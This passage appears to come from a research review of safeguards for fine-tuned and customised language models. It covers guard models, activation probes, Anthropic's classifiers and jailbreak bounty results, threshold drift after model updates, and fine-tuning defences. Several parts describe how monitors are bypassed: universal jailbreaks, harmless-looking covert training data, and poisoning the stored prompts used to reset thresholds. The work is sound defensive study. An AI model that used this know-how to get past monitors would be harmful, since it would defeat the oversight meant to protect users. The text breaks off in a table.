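Many guard models are language models that a developer has fine-tuned to recognise a fixed list of harms, such as violence, fraud or weapons. Examples include Meta's Llama Guard, Google's ShieldGemma, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and IBM's Granite Guardian. The list is built into the guard, and Meta has changed Llama Guard's list between releases, so a deployer who upgrades gets a new definition of harm as well as a new classifier. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, left Llama Guard out of their main comparisons because its list had changed.

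OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight model, instead checks each text against a policy the deployer has written. A pesticide maker's policy could allow questions about treating a field but prohibit questions about poisoning a person. This suits customised assistants because the deployer can change the definition of harm by editing the policy rather than retraining a classifier.

Google DeepMind tested a similar design by giving ordinary Gemini models a written instruction to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tried eight other versions of the instruction and saw no significant improvement. Editing a policy is quick, but it may not fix a guard's mistakes.

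### Activation probes and long prompts

The simplest activation probe multiplies each of the main model's activations by a learned weight and adds up the results:

$$s(x)=w\cdot a(x)+b,\qquad \text{flag if } s(x)\ge T$$

Here a(x) is the activations at one layer on prompt x, w and b are the probe's learned parameters, and T is the threshold. The main model computes the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation.

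A prompt has a separate set of activations for each token, and the probe has to combine them. Averaging can hide a short harmful request inside a long document. If ten tokens score 5 each and the other 990 score −1, the average is −0.94, which looks harmless. Kramár and colleagues instead slide a window of ten tokens along the prompt and keep the highest score:

$$s(x)=\max_{t}\;\frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t}\alpha_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t}\alpha_j}$$

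The number v_j is token j's harm score, and α_j is a learned weight for how much that token matters. In the example, the highest window scores 5. The actual probe has ten sets of these learned scores and weights.

The team compared this probe with a simple averaging probe and with two Gemini models given the written instruction. All the test prompts were of a different type from the training prompts.

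| Share of test prompts judged wrongly | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Window probe | Averaging probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless coding prompts flagged | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 14.1% | 6.7% | 6.7% | 11.4% |
| Short attack requests missed | 8.6% | 16.0% | 8.6% | 13.7% |
| Attack requests in very long prompts missed | 6.1% | 13.4% | 3.0% | 99.1% |
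| Attacks spread over a conversation missed | 13.5% | 20.9% | 26.3% | 63.3% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 8.7% | 10.6% | 2.4% | 70.5% |
| Attack requests reworded by a language model missed | 20.7% | 33.9% | 42.5% | 47.6% |

The window probe solved the problem with long prompts, although its developers had trained it only on short ones. It did worse than both Gemini models on conversations and on reworded requests. The paper claims in one passage that a variant of this probe outperformed all the language models, but in the main results Gemini 2.5 Flash has the lowest overall error, 2.04% against 2.50%. These overall figures are low partly because the formula weights a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. This weighting is reasonable for a product with many users, but an error of about 2% does not mean that the monitor catches 98% of attacks.

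A cascade combines the two approaches. The probe scores every prompt and classifies the clear cases, and the system sends only prompts with scores between two thresholds to the larger model. Sending 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower overall error than either the probe or Flash alone, at a small fraction of Flash's cost. The error bars overlap, so the evidence for the saving is stronger than the evidence for the lower error.

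Google has put probes informed by this work into public versions of Gemini. The published tests cover prompts but not answers, and only one kind of harm. Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques do little to reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the monitor.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's monitors start from a written set of rules, which the company calls a constitution. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), by Sharma and colleagues, explains that the rules describe which content is harmful and which is permissible. The developers use them to generate many artificial examples, vary those examples, and add large pools of harmless text to reduce false alarms. They then train the monitors, which are classifiers, on this data. To cover a new danger, they can change the rules and generate new data instead of waiting for real attacks to accumulate.

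The 2025 system had one classifier that read the prompt and another that read the answer as it streamed, without seeing the prompt. In further testing, attacks got past both, including some that had the model write answers that looked harmless on their own. Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which reads each answer together with its prompt. They then built a cascade of a small and a large exchange classifier, and finally replaced the small one with a probe.

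Training a probe to judge unfinished answers raises a difficulty with the labels. A label describes the whole exchange, so a harmful exchange with a harmless introduction would teach the probe that such introductions are suspicious. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this in two steps. They first average the probe's score over the last 16 tokens, so that one odd token can't trigger it. They then weight each position t in the training loss by its averaged score z_t:

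$$L=\sum_t \omega_t\,\ell(y,z_t),\qquad \omega_t=\frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_{u}e^{z_u}}$$

Here y is the label, and ℓ is the ordinary loss for a yes-or-no prediction. If an exchange has three positions with averaged scores of −4, −4 and 2, the third position gets more than 99% of the weight. The low scores at the first two positions therefore add almost nothing to the loss when the exchange is harmful. If it is harmless, nearly all of the loss comes from the false alarm at the third position.

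The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier human attacks, with every monitor set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. A probe that read all the layers of Claude Sonnet 4 let about 1.4% of the attacks through, almost as few as a classifier built from the much larger Claude Haiku 4.5. The probe and the classifier tended to make different mistakes, so combining them worked better than using either alone. The researchers chose the mixture using the same test data, so the combined result is slightly optimistic.

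In the final system, the probe scores every exchange and escalates about 5.5% to the Haiku classifier. The decision on an escalated exchange is based on 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. Unlike Google's cascade, this system never refuses on the probe's score alone.

### What human attackers broke

Anthropic worries more about universal jailbreaks, strategies that work on most questions in a dangerous field, than about jailbreaks that work on one question but may fail on the next. In its trials, Anthropic gave participants eight questions related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and paid bounties for strategies that got detailed answers. An answer counted as harmful if it satisfied at least half as many points on a marking scheme as an unguarded model's answer did. Cunningham and colleagues call a strategy a high-risk vulnerability if it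 succeeded on more than five of the eight questions.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 attempts | Strategies that worked on all eight questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.87 | 4 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.89 | 1 |
| Cascade of two exchange classifiers | 569,000 | 5 | 0.88 | None in the bounty trial |
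| Final system with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.51 | None |

Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and needed 30 hours to find its one high-risk vulnerability. The strategies that fully broke the older design took an average of 27 hours each, and the one that fully broke the single exchange classifier took 100.

The vulnerability counts are too small to rank the newer systems. At the two-classifier cascade's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, and would produce one or none nearly half the time. There is stronger evidence that all three newer designs improved on the old one. Together they had 8 vulnerabilities in about 993,000 attempts, less than half the old rate. This comparison is still imperfect, because the systems guarded different Claude models and Anthropic changed the questions and bounties between trials.

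According to a footnote in the paper, expert attackers outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-classifier cascade, with substantial effort and automated tools. The "none" in the table therefore describes only what paid participants achieved in the time they had, and the same caution applies to the final system. The trials are still unusually strong evidence for a monitor, because people could adapt their attacks over many hours instead of running a fixed list.

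Tests of other filters had similar results. In *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection* (2025), Swanda, Chang and colleagues at Cisco, which sells this kind of protection, conclude that attackers can bypass every current detection system under some conditions. They recommend updating monitors quickly instead of relying on one good classifier. In their system, analysts first write a simple text-matching rule for a new attack, then later retrain the classifiers on generated examples of that attack. They also run a new version silently beside the old one before release, because retraining can make a classifier block harmless requests that it used to allow.

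Anthropic tested its monitors only with its own models. Anyone who wants to use a similar system with a fine-tuned or community-modified model needs other evidence that it would work.

### Specialist requests and unfamiliar answers

Customisation affects a prompt classifier by changing the requests users send. For example, almost all the questions sent to an assistant for security engineers are about security flaws, which a general chatbot is rarely asked about.

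In the Gemini tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 0.3% of harmless coding prompts but 14.1% of harmless security questions, such as requests to review code for weaknesses. The published rates fit a set of 149 security questions, of which Flash wrongly flagged 21 and the window probe 10. The gap between the two monitors could easily change with another set of questions, but Flash's increase from 0.3% to 14.1% is too large to be due to chance. Anthropic's probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the company's text classifiers did.

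Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, found a larger effect with simpler probes. He trained them on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts in which safe and unsafe requests share alarming words, such as "kill" in requests about killing a computer process and killing a person. He then tested them on OR-Bench, which contains harmless prompts that sound harmful. The probes flagged 29% to 42% of these but at most 3% of ordinary instructions, so they apparently responded partly to how dangerous a prompt sounded.

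Tsatsos also found that thresholds did not carry over between the two sets. A threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest caught only 19% to 34% of those in OR-Bench. A company that uses a monitor's default threshold could therefore get too many false alarms or miss most unsafe prompts. These probes had far less training data than Google's or Anthropic's, so production monitors should do better. Still, a company needs to measure both kinds of error on its own users' requests.

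All of these experiments used public or artificial prompts that resemble what specialist users might ask, rather than live traffic from a customised product. Any conclusion about a real legal or medical assistant is therefore an inference.

The case for concern about answer classifiers is more indirect. A fine-tuned model may write in a company's shorthand, another language or a format such as computer code. A classifier trained on ordinary English answers will probably judge such text less reliably, since Swanda and colleagues note that detectors often misclassify inputs unlike their training data. Giving the classifier the prompt as well as the answer should help, as it did when attackers deliberately disguised answers. These expectations are based on how the classifiers work, not on tests with customised models.

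### Testing old probes on altered models

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026), Duan trained probes on two open-weight models, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B, and then applied the same probes, unchanged, to altered versions of those models. Some versions were quantised, and others had low-rank adapters trained for following general instructions, for safety, or for removing personal information from text.

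He measured ranking accuracy, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. He counted a drop of 0.05 or more as large, and a probe with an accuracy below 0.70 as unusable.

| Change to the main model | Probes with a large drop | Unusable probes |
|---|---|---|
| Quantisation | 1.9% | 0% |
| Fine-tuning with an adapter | 43.3% | 13.8% |
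| The same adapter merged into the weights | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| Adapter trained on a quantised model | 53.8% | 13.8% |

The damage depended heavily on what the probe was meant to detect. Probes for personal information had a large drop in 57% of cases, probes for harmful requests in 36%, and probes that distinguished requests a model should refuse from similar safe ones in 8%. Two of the seven fine-tuning conditions deliberately changed how the model handled personal information, which may partly explain the 57% figure. In a smaller check, probes that read the model's answer lost 0.082 in ranking accuracy, compared with 0.030 for probes that read the prompt.

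The information had mostly moved rather than disappeared. When Duan trained new probes on the altered models, they typically recovered 98% of the lost accuracy. He also found a repair that needs no labelled examples:

1. Run the same unlabelled prompts through the original and the altered model, and record both sets of activations.
2. Fit a matrix A that converts the new activations into the old ones.
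3. Give the converted activations to the old probe, so that its score becomes s(x) = w·A a′(x) + b, where a′(x) stands for the altered model's activations.

This repaired all 111 damaged probes in the test, though the standard was lenient. A repair counted if it recovered half the lost accuracy or brought the probe back above 0.70. The probes for harmful requests did better, returning to their original level of about 0.95.

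Tsatsos reached a more reassuring result with heavier changes. He trained probes on four base models, which have had only their initial training, and applied them to the chat versions and to versions trained on a stronger model's written reasoning. Ranking accuracy changed by between −0.011 and +0.027 on XSTest and between −0.015 and +0.053 on OR-Bench, even though the direction that separates safe from unsafe prompts in the activations had turned by 17 to 35 degrees. The turn had little effect partly because a probe reads activations only along its own direction, w. A change at right angles to w does not affect the probe's score, so the size of the turn is a poor guide to whether the probe still works.

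The choice of layer may explain some of the disagreement. Duan tested probes at six fixed depths and found the failures concentrated in particular combinations of task and layer. Tsatsos used whichever layer worked best on the original model, as a developer would. Shire and Kim also chose the best layer, and in their main comparisons ranking accuracy never changed by more than 0.006. Duan's failure rates may therefore overstate the risk that a carefully chosen probe will fail to detect harmful requests. But his experiments are closer to what customers do, because he trained adapters while Tsatsos used models that large developers had released.

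### Stable rankings and drifting thresholds

Ranking accuracy does not take into account the threshold above which the monitor blocks a prompt. Suppose scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the mean is 0 for harmless prompts and 3 for harmful ones. A threshold of 2.33 wrongly flags 1% of harmless prompts and catches 75% of harmful ones. If fine-tuning lowers every score by 1, the ranking stays the same, but the monitor catches only 37% of harmful prompts. If fine-tuning raises every score by 1, the monitor wrongly flags 9% of harmless prompts.

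Shire and Kim found both kinds of failure in real models. They trained probes, set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the main model with a newer public version and kept everything else fixed. They made 18 comparisons across 16 updates. The false-positive rate at least doubled in ten comparisons and fell by more than half in one. The largest increase, from 1.01% to 15.12%, came when a base version of Mistral 7B was replaced by its chat version. In the opposite case, an update from one Mistral chat model to the next cut detection of harmful prompts from 74% to 37%, almost exactly as in the example. Ranking accuracy fell only from 0.978 to 0.973, so a developer who checked only that number would have missed the drop in detection.

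Tsatsos's results suggest the same drift. His probes ranked prompts about as well on the reasoning models as on the base models, but their false-alarm rate on harmless prompts that sound harmful rose from 29–42% to 38–68%.

Most customers fine-tune a chat model, and the results for that case were better. Of the eight updates that started from a model with some chat training, six kept the false-positive rate within a factor of two. Shire and Kim caution that they changed the data and the input format between the two halves of the study, so the kind of update may not explain the difference. They also trained their own adapters and found that safety fine-tuning changed the false-positive rate more than general fine-tuning of the same length. A host that adds refusal training to a downloaded model should therefore recheck its probe.

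The check needs only a stored set of harmless prompts. The host runs them through the old and the new model and records the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the probe's scores each time. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, the false-positive rate changes by this factor:

$$G=\frac{1-\Phi\bigl((T-\mu_{1})/\sigma_{1}\bigr)}{1-\Phi\bigl((T-\mu_{0})/\sigma_{0}\bigr)}$$

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, and the subscripts 0 and 1 mark the old and new models. Shire and Kim raise an alarm if G is at least 2 or at most 0.5. In the first half of their study, across all the layers they tested, this rule caught 92% of the harmful shifts and passed 90% of the harmless ones. A check based on ranking accuracy caught 2% of the harmful shifts.

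Resetting the threshold on the stored prompts then brought false positives to between 0.96 and 1.02 times the target. Duan's realignment preserved the ranking but did not reliably correct the false-positive rate. With one way of fitting the matrix, the rate was still off by a factor of more than 1.5 in every case, and with another, it was off by that much in three to six cases out of nine. Someone who realigns a probe should therefore also reset its threshold.

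The reset relies on the stored prompts being harmless. When Shire and Kim let an attacker replace 1% of them, the new threshold flagged less than 2% of harmful prompts. In another test, an attacker who controlled the fine-tuning could sometimes weaken detection of one type of harm without triggering either check. Testing the probe on a separate set of labelled harmful prompts revealed the weakened detection, but the researchers designed that check after seeing the attack, and no attacker tried to adapt to it. A host that accepts altered models from strangers needs such a set, because harmless prompts alone can't show whether the probe still catches harmful ones.

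### Fine-tuning the guard itself

A company may also want to adapt the guard model to its field. In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026; not the TamperBench team) tested whether this is safe. They fine-tuned three guard models on 2,000 harmless general instructions and gave each model 20 harmful prompts before and after. Granite Guardian's refusal rate fell from 85% to 0%. The refusal rate of WildGuard, from the Allen Institute for AI, fell from 35% to 5%, while Llama Guard 3's rose from 5% to 15%.

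The measurement is too weak to support the exact figures. The researchers searched the outputs for words of refusal, but guard models label text rather than decline requests. Llama Guard 3 "refused" only one of the 20 prompts before any fine-tuning, and 90% of its outputs counted as neither refusal nor compliance, which suggests that the test misclassified many of them. Granite Guardian's collapse looks more serious because its activations no longer distinguished harmful from harmless prompts. However, the measured distance between the two groups was exactly zero, which could also mean that this particular training run had failed.

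A larger test on WildGuard used four sets of harmful requests and Llama Guard 3 as the judge. The attack success rate rose from 9.2% to 17.1% after fine-tuning, a smaller but more believable effect. The training data also limits what the experiment can show, because it consisted of general instructions, which teach a model to answer questions. A company adapting a guard would more likely use texts labelled acceptable or unacceptable, which might do less damage.

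Hossain, Puppala and colleagues also propose a defence that penalises changes during fine-tuning to the guard's activations along the directions that best separate harmful from harmless prompts. With this penalty, Granite Guardian kept a refusal rate of 75%, and the attack success rate on WildGuard fell to 3.6%, below its original level. A deployer who does not want to rely on this defence can instead write a policy for a guard that accepts one as input, and leave the guard's weights unchanged. This avoids damage from fine-tuning, but the guard may still misapply the policy.

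## Tests of customisation services run by a provider

A provider that sells fine-tuning keeps the original and altered weights on its own machines, so it can intervene at every stage of a customer's project. Hossain and colleagues point out that defences used during or after fine-tuning depend on this central control, so they are useful mainly to commercial services.

OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform in stages. On 7 May 2026, it stopped accepting organisations that had never fine-tuned a model, and on 2 July it excluded those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. Under the schedule in OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the remaining customers can't start new training jobs from 6 January 2027, but their existing models will keep running until OpenAI retires the base models. The models on offer are also old. OpenAI's *Model optimization*, a guide for developers,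 lists versions of GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and o4-mini for fine-tuning but recommends GPT-5.6 for new work. The best open-weight models are now stronger than those listed for fine-tuning, so misuse of this service would probably add little danger.

### Checking customers and their data

Casper and colleagues list customer identity checks among the measures available to a developer that controls access to its model. These checks make it harder for a banned customer to return under a new name, which matters because an attacker who can retry many times is much more likely to succeed. They do not make the training any safer, and none of the experiments below includes them.

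The provider can next screen the training data. According to documentation from March 2025, Microsoft does this automatically when a customer imports data. If the screen finds harmful content above a set severity, the training job fails, and Microsoft tells the customer which kinds of harm it found, such as violence or self-harm. This information helps an honest customer clean up the data, but it also gives a dishonest one some idea of what the filter detected.

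In *Lisa*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) tested a similar screen on Llama 2 7B. They filtered datasets of 5,000 examples, part harmful and part ordinary text classification, with a classifier that misses 7.7% of harmful examples. Assuming that the filter removes no harmless examples, a dataset that is one-tenth harmful keeps about 39 harmful examples, less than 1% of what remains. A dataset that is four-fifths harmful keeps about 308, nearly a quarter of what remains. The filter therefore protects much less well against a customer who uploads mostly harmful data.

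The results fit this arithmetic. When a tenth of the data was harmful, filtering reduced the attack success rate after fine-tuning from 46.2% to 35.0%, close to the level after fine-tuning on clean data. When four-fifths was harmful, it reduced the rate only from 45.4% to 43.2%. These figures may overstate the filter's benefit, because the researchers used the filter's own classifier to judge the model's answers. If the classifier fails to recognise some kind of harm, it lets those training examples through and then misses the resulting harmful answers.

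### Mixing in safety examples

Huang and colleagues designed Lisa to deal with harmful data that a filter misses. The provider alternates between training on its own safety examples, which pair harmful requests with refusals, and training on the customer's data. In the main experiments, each cycle had 100 steps on safety examples and 900 on the customer's data. The two parts minimise:

$$\text{safety examples: }\; f(w)+\frac{\rho}{2}\|w-w_{\text{prev}}\|^2\qquad\quad \text{customer's data: }\; h(w)+\frac{\rho}{2}\|w-w_{\text{prev}}\|^2$$

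f and h are the ordinary training losses on the two datasets, and w_prev is the model's weights at the last switch between datasets. The squared term penalises moving away from those weights, and ρ sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, 900 steps on the customer's data can move the model so far that the next 100 safety steps don't bring it back.

The researchers compared Lisa with simpler methods on datasets that ranged from clean to 30% harmful. The averages were:

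| Training method | Attack success rate | Accuracy on the customer's task |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 48.3% | 95.3% |
| Safety examples mixed into the customer's data | 43.3% | 95.3% |
| Alternation without the penalty | 46.1% | 95.2% |
| Penalty without safety examples | 32.5% | 87.0% |
| Lisa (alternation with the penalty) | 39.6% | 94.8% |

Most of Lisa's benefit evidently comes from the penalty. Used alone, the penalty gave the lowest attack success rate, but it also stopped the model from learning the task properly. Adding the safety examples let the model learn the task but reduced the protection somewhat. None of these models was safe in absolute terms, partly because the researchers had given the base model only a modest amount of safety training, and it still answered about a third of harmful requests before it was trained on any customer data.

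A provider can also strengthen the model before the customer's data arrive. Vaccine, which trains a model to keep refusing despite shifts in its activations, barely helped on its own in this test, with an average attack success rate of 46.9%. Vaccine followed by Lisa reduced the rate to 32.9% and kept accuracy at 94.0%. This is some evidence that defences applied before and during fine-tuning complement each other.

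### Restricting the direction of weight updates

Lisa limits how far the weights move. Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, instead restrict the direction in which a customer's low-rank adapter moves them. Their method compares a developer's chat model with the base model it came from. For each layer, let W be the table of weights and ΔW the change made by the customer's adapter. Then:

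$$V=W_{\text{chat}}-W_{\text{base}},\qquad C=\frac{VV^{\top}}{\|V\|_F},\qquad \text{replace }\Delta W\text{ by }C\,\Delta W\;\text{ if }\;\cos(\Delta W,\;C\,\Delta W)<\tau$$

V is the change that the developer's chat and safety training made to the layer's weights, and ‖V‖_F measures its size. Multiplying by C keeps the part of the customer's change that lies along the directions in V and suppresses the rest. If the cosine is high, the customer's change already lies mostly along those directions, so the provider leaves it as it is. The threshold τ therefore determines how many layers the method alters. The method needs no safety examples or further training, and a provider normally has the models from before and after the developer's training.

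After ordinary fine-tuning on 100 purely harmful examples, Llama 2 7B Chat answered 95.8% of harmful requests without refusing. With Safe LoRA the share was 3.0%, the same as for the original model. But Hsu and colleagues applied the restriction to every layer in this test, and the resulting model also scored almost the same as the original in conversation (6.34 and 6.31 out of 10). The method may simply have cancelled the fine-tuning. That would be a good outcome when all the data are harmful, but the test reveals little about how well the method would work for a customer with a legitimate task.

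In a more informative test, the researchers mixed 1,000 dialogue summaries with the 100 harmful examples and restricted only about 11% of the layers. For comparison, they tested a second defence that added ten safety examples to the training data.

| Llama 2 7B Chat | Summary quality | Harmful requests answered without refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 34.0% | 3.0% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 50.7% | 45.5% |
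| With ten safety examples added | 50.2% | 10.3% |
| With Safe LoRA | 49.8% | 8.8% |

Safe LoRA preserved nearly all of the improvement in summaries and most of the refusals, but adding ten safety examples worked almost as well. The rates are consistent with a test set of 330 requests, which would put the two defences five answers apart. On Llama 3 8B Instruct, the safety examples did better, with a rate of 8.5% compared with 10.3% for Safe LoRA.

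Safe LoRA had a much larger advantage after fine-tuning on about 50,000 harmless instructions. The model answered 86.7% of harmful requests without refusing after ordinary fine-tuning, 80% with safety examples and 6.7% with Safe LoRA. The comparison with safety examples was hardly fair, because the researchers again added only ten, this time to a dataset roughly 45 times as large. They also detected refusals by searching for set phrases, which can count a vague or useless answer as harmful. A language model that rated the answers from 1 (safe) to 5 gave the ordinary fine-tuned model an average of only 2.25, so many of the answers counted as harmful were probably not very dangerous. Safe LoRA still did best on that measure, at 1.09.

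Hsu and colleagues warn that attackers who know the method might get around it. The directions in V also come from everything the chat training changed, including tone and helpfulness, so a harmful change could in principle lie along them.

### Repairing the model afterwards

A provider can also let the customer's training run normally and repair the result. Huang, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2024), in *Antidote*, do this by pruning, which means setting selected weights to zero. (Antidote is unrelated to AntiDote, the defence that trains a second network to act as the attacker.) They run the fine-tuned model on a set of harmful requests and answers, D, and score each weight by how much it contributes:

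$$h_j=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{X\in D}|w_j|\cdot\|X_j\|$$

Here w_j is the weight and X_j is the activation it multiplies. A large weight that receives strong activations on harmful text gets a high score. The provider then removes the highest-scoring weights, which were the top 20% in most of the experiments.

The same lead researcher developed Lisa, and the *Antidote* experiments exposed a weakness in it. In the test below, a fifth of the data was harmful and the customer's task was school mathematics. Each cell gives the attack success rate, then the share of mathematics problems the model solved.

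| Learning rate | Ordinary fine-tuning | Lisa | Antidote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 70.3% / 14.0% | 55.0% / 5.7% | 61.8% / 11.2% |
| 0.00001 | 80.1% / 23.1% | 64.4% / 13.6% | 65.6% / 17.5% |
| 0.0001 | 77.8% / 21.9% | 73.2% / 21.9% | 65.3% / 16.1% |
| 0.001 | 79.8% / 23.3% | 77.3% / 24.7% | 68.8% / 20.4% |

Lisa protected the model well only at settings where the model learned little mathematics. When the model learned the task as well as an ordinary fine-tuned model, most of the protection was lost. Longer training also removed most of the protection. This is a serious problem for a commercial service, because customers pay for a model that has learned their task.

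Antidote depended less on the training settings, but it left attack success rates above 60% and usually lowered accuracy somewhat. In a different task, removing 25% of the weights reduced the attack success rate to 57%, but accuracy dropped to 80%, compared with about 95% when only 1% were removed. Antidote did not help after fine-tuning on clean data, where the attack success rate was 52.9% with it and 52.3% without it.

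There is also reason to doubt the method's premise that pruning removes specifically harmful weights. When Huang and colleagues scored the weights on harmless data instead, the attack success rate rose by only 1.1 points on average. When they used no data and removed the largest weights, the rate was 72.1%, compared with 69.3% for weights chosen with 1,000 harmful examples. Much of the benefit may come from disrupting whatever the model learned most recently. Adding Vaccine before fine-tuning improved Antidote's result by about 2.5 points, but adding both Vaccine and Lisa improved it by less than one point, so more layers of defence do not always give more protection.

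### Testing the finished model

According to OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, the company tests each fine-tuned model in 13 categories, which include hate, violence, self-harm and instructions for illegal acts. Each category has a pass threshold. If too many answers fail, OpenAI blocks deployment and tells the customer which categories were responsible. Microsoft's documentation describes a similar test between training and deployment.

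A test of this kind checks what the model does, so it can catch damage from data that looked harmless during screening. It can also block ordinary customers. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer with a dataset about planning data analysis reported that the same data and settings had passed before and now failed. Someone replied that OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent this. One complaint can't establish how often such errors occur, but it shows that a customer's product can depend on a test that changes.

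### Harm that no single example reveals

In *Covert Malicious Finetuning*, Halawi, Wei and colleagues (2024) showed that a dataset can teach a model harmful behaviour even when every example in it looks innocent. The version of GPT-4 they trained this way could evade data inspection, safety tests, and classifiers on prompts and answers. In *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs*, Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025) argue that the problem is general, because any defence that looks for individual harmful training examples or requests fails when each one is harmless by itself.

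Looking at the whole dataset might reveal malice that is hard to detect in individual examples. Suppose that each example is only 1% more likely to appear in a malicious dataset than in an honest one. No filter could reasonably reject an example on such slight evidence. But if 5,000 examples each provide this evidence independently, together they favour malice by a factor of 1.01⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 4 × 10²¹. The practical difficulty is that the checker has to know which feature of the examples to look at.

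Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, gave this job to a language model. Their auditor, built on Claude Sonnet 4, works like an investigator:

1. It reads some of the training examples and can request a summary of the whole dataset.
2. It forms a guess about what the data might teach.
3. It puts questions designed to reveal that behaviour to both the original and the fine-tuned model, and compares the answers.
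4. It gives the training job a risk score from 0 to 10.

The third step matters because a model can pass a standard safety test and misbehave only under conditions that its customer knows. The researchers tested the auditor on eight malicious fine-tuned models and five harmless ones, all made through OpenAI's service, and audited each model 20 times with each set of tools. They picked eight attacks that had evaded the existing defences, so the test does not measure what share of all attacks OpenAI stops.

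| What the auditor could do | Detected with no false positives | Detected at 1% false positives | Detected at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run a standard set of harmful requests | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Read training examples | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Read examples and question both models | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| The same, with a standard test adapted to the suspected attack | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
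| Use all tools | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

Combining the data with targeted questions clearly worked better than a fixed test. With all its tools, the auditor detected each of the eight attacks at least some of the time at the 1% level, including covert attacks that content filters miss.

The exact figures are fragile because each row includes only 100 audits of harmless models. A single false alarm is the difference between a false positive rate of 0% and 1%, and allowing it raised detection with all tools from 6.2% to 56.2%. The harmless audits also came from only five models, which the researchers had chosen partly because they were hard to judge. A provider would need a much larger sample of ordinary customers' jobs to set a threshold with any confidence.

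Some of the false alarms were reasonable. One harmless model, fine-tuned on a language with little training data, occasionally failed to refuse harmful requests, although its answers were not very coherent. Egler and colleagues note that a strong enough auditor can get even a harmless model to misbehave. It is then hard to tell a malicious customer from one whose data weakened refusals by accident. This distinction matters more when a provider decides whether to ban the customer than when it decides whether to release the model.

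The researchers had ten auditors examine each training job and give their reports to a final auditor, which could investigate further. When the auditors could only inspect the training data and question the models, this arrangement detected 49.4% of attacks with no false positives, compared with 5.6% for a single auditor. A service receives far fewer training jobs than prompts, so it can examine each job more closely and have people review the doubtful ones.

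Egler and colleagues conclude that attackers could still often evade their auditor. They tried to distract it with misleading training data and failed, but they expect a more skilled attacker might succeed. Their use of Sonnet also limited the test. They chose it because the safeguards around the stronger Claude Opus 4 made that model refuse to examine some of the dangerous material. Newer models may well make better auditors, but a provider would have to exempt them from the monitors that protect ordinary users.

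### Monitoring use and withdrawing a model

The provider can run monitors alongside the customer's model after release, but must first recheck the threshold of any activation probe. Monitors check only one exchange at a time unless the provider designs them otherwise.

A provider that checks the whole account could look for later prompts that share unusual features with the training data, which it has already seen, or for a series of harmless-looking requests that add up to a dangerous project. Egler and colleagues left monitoring during use to future work, so their detection rates don't include any attacks that such monitoring would catch later.

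If someone finds a problem, the provider can withdraw the model from all users at once. It can also re-audit old models when better methods appear, if it has kept the training data. These controls on existing models will matter more at OpenAI after January 2027, when there will be no new training data to screen but customers will still use the models they have already made.

### Assistants customised only by written instructions

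When a customer writes instructions for an assistant instead of training it, the provider has no dataset to screen and no weight changes to restrict or repair. It can read the instructions in full, which is far easier than checking thousands of training examples. It can also give the model the same harmful requests with and without the instructions, and attribute any change in its behaviour to the instructions.

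The test has to include the customer's actual instructions. In two of the eight attacks that Egler and colleagues studied, the fine-tuned model became harmful when particular instructions came before the request. An unaltered model should resist such instructions better because its refusal training is intact, but passing a test without the customer's instructions would still be poor evidence that the finished assistant is safe. If a customer edits the instructions after approval, the provider has to repeat the test.

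The provider's monitors work as they do for any other user of the same model, because the activations still come from the weights on which the provider trained its probes. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* refers developers to the company's own safety classifiers, cybersecurity checks and misalignment monitoring, and offers them a free moderation service for their products. Filters of this kind screen for harmful content, so they are less suited to catching an assistant that breaks a provider's rules in polite, harmless-looking language, for example by posing as a licensed doctor. To catch that, a monitor needs the rule and the assistant's instructions as well as its answer. A guard model that accepts a written policy could use all three.

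## Measurements of cost

Adversarial training requires the developer to do extra computation once, before release, while a monitor requires whoever runs it to do a little on every prompt for as long as the product exists. Adversarial training may also make a model worse at ordinary work, as TAR did, and a monitor interrupts harmless users and may expose their prompts to reviewers.

### Computing time for adversarial training

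*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* provides the most direct comparison. It reports timings for PATCHER and four other training methods, probably measured on Qwen2.5-1.5B, the very small model used in most of its tests.

| Training method | Hours | Memory |
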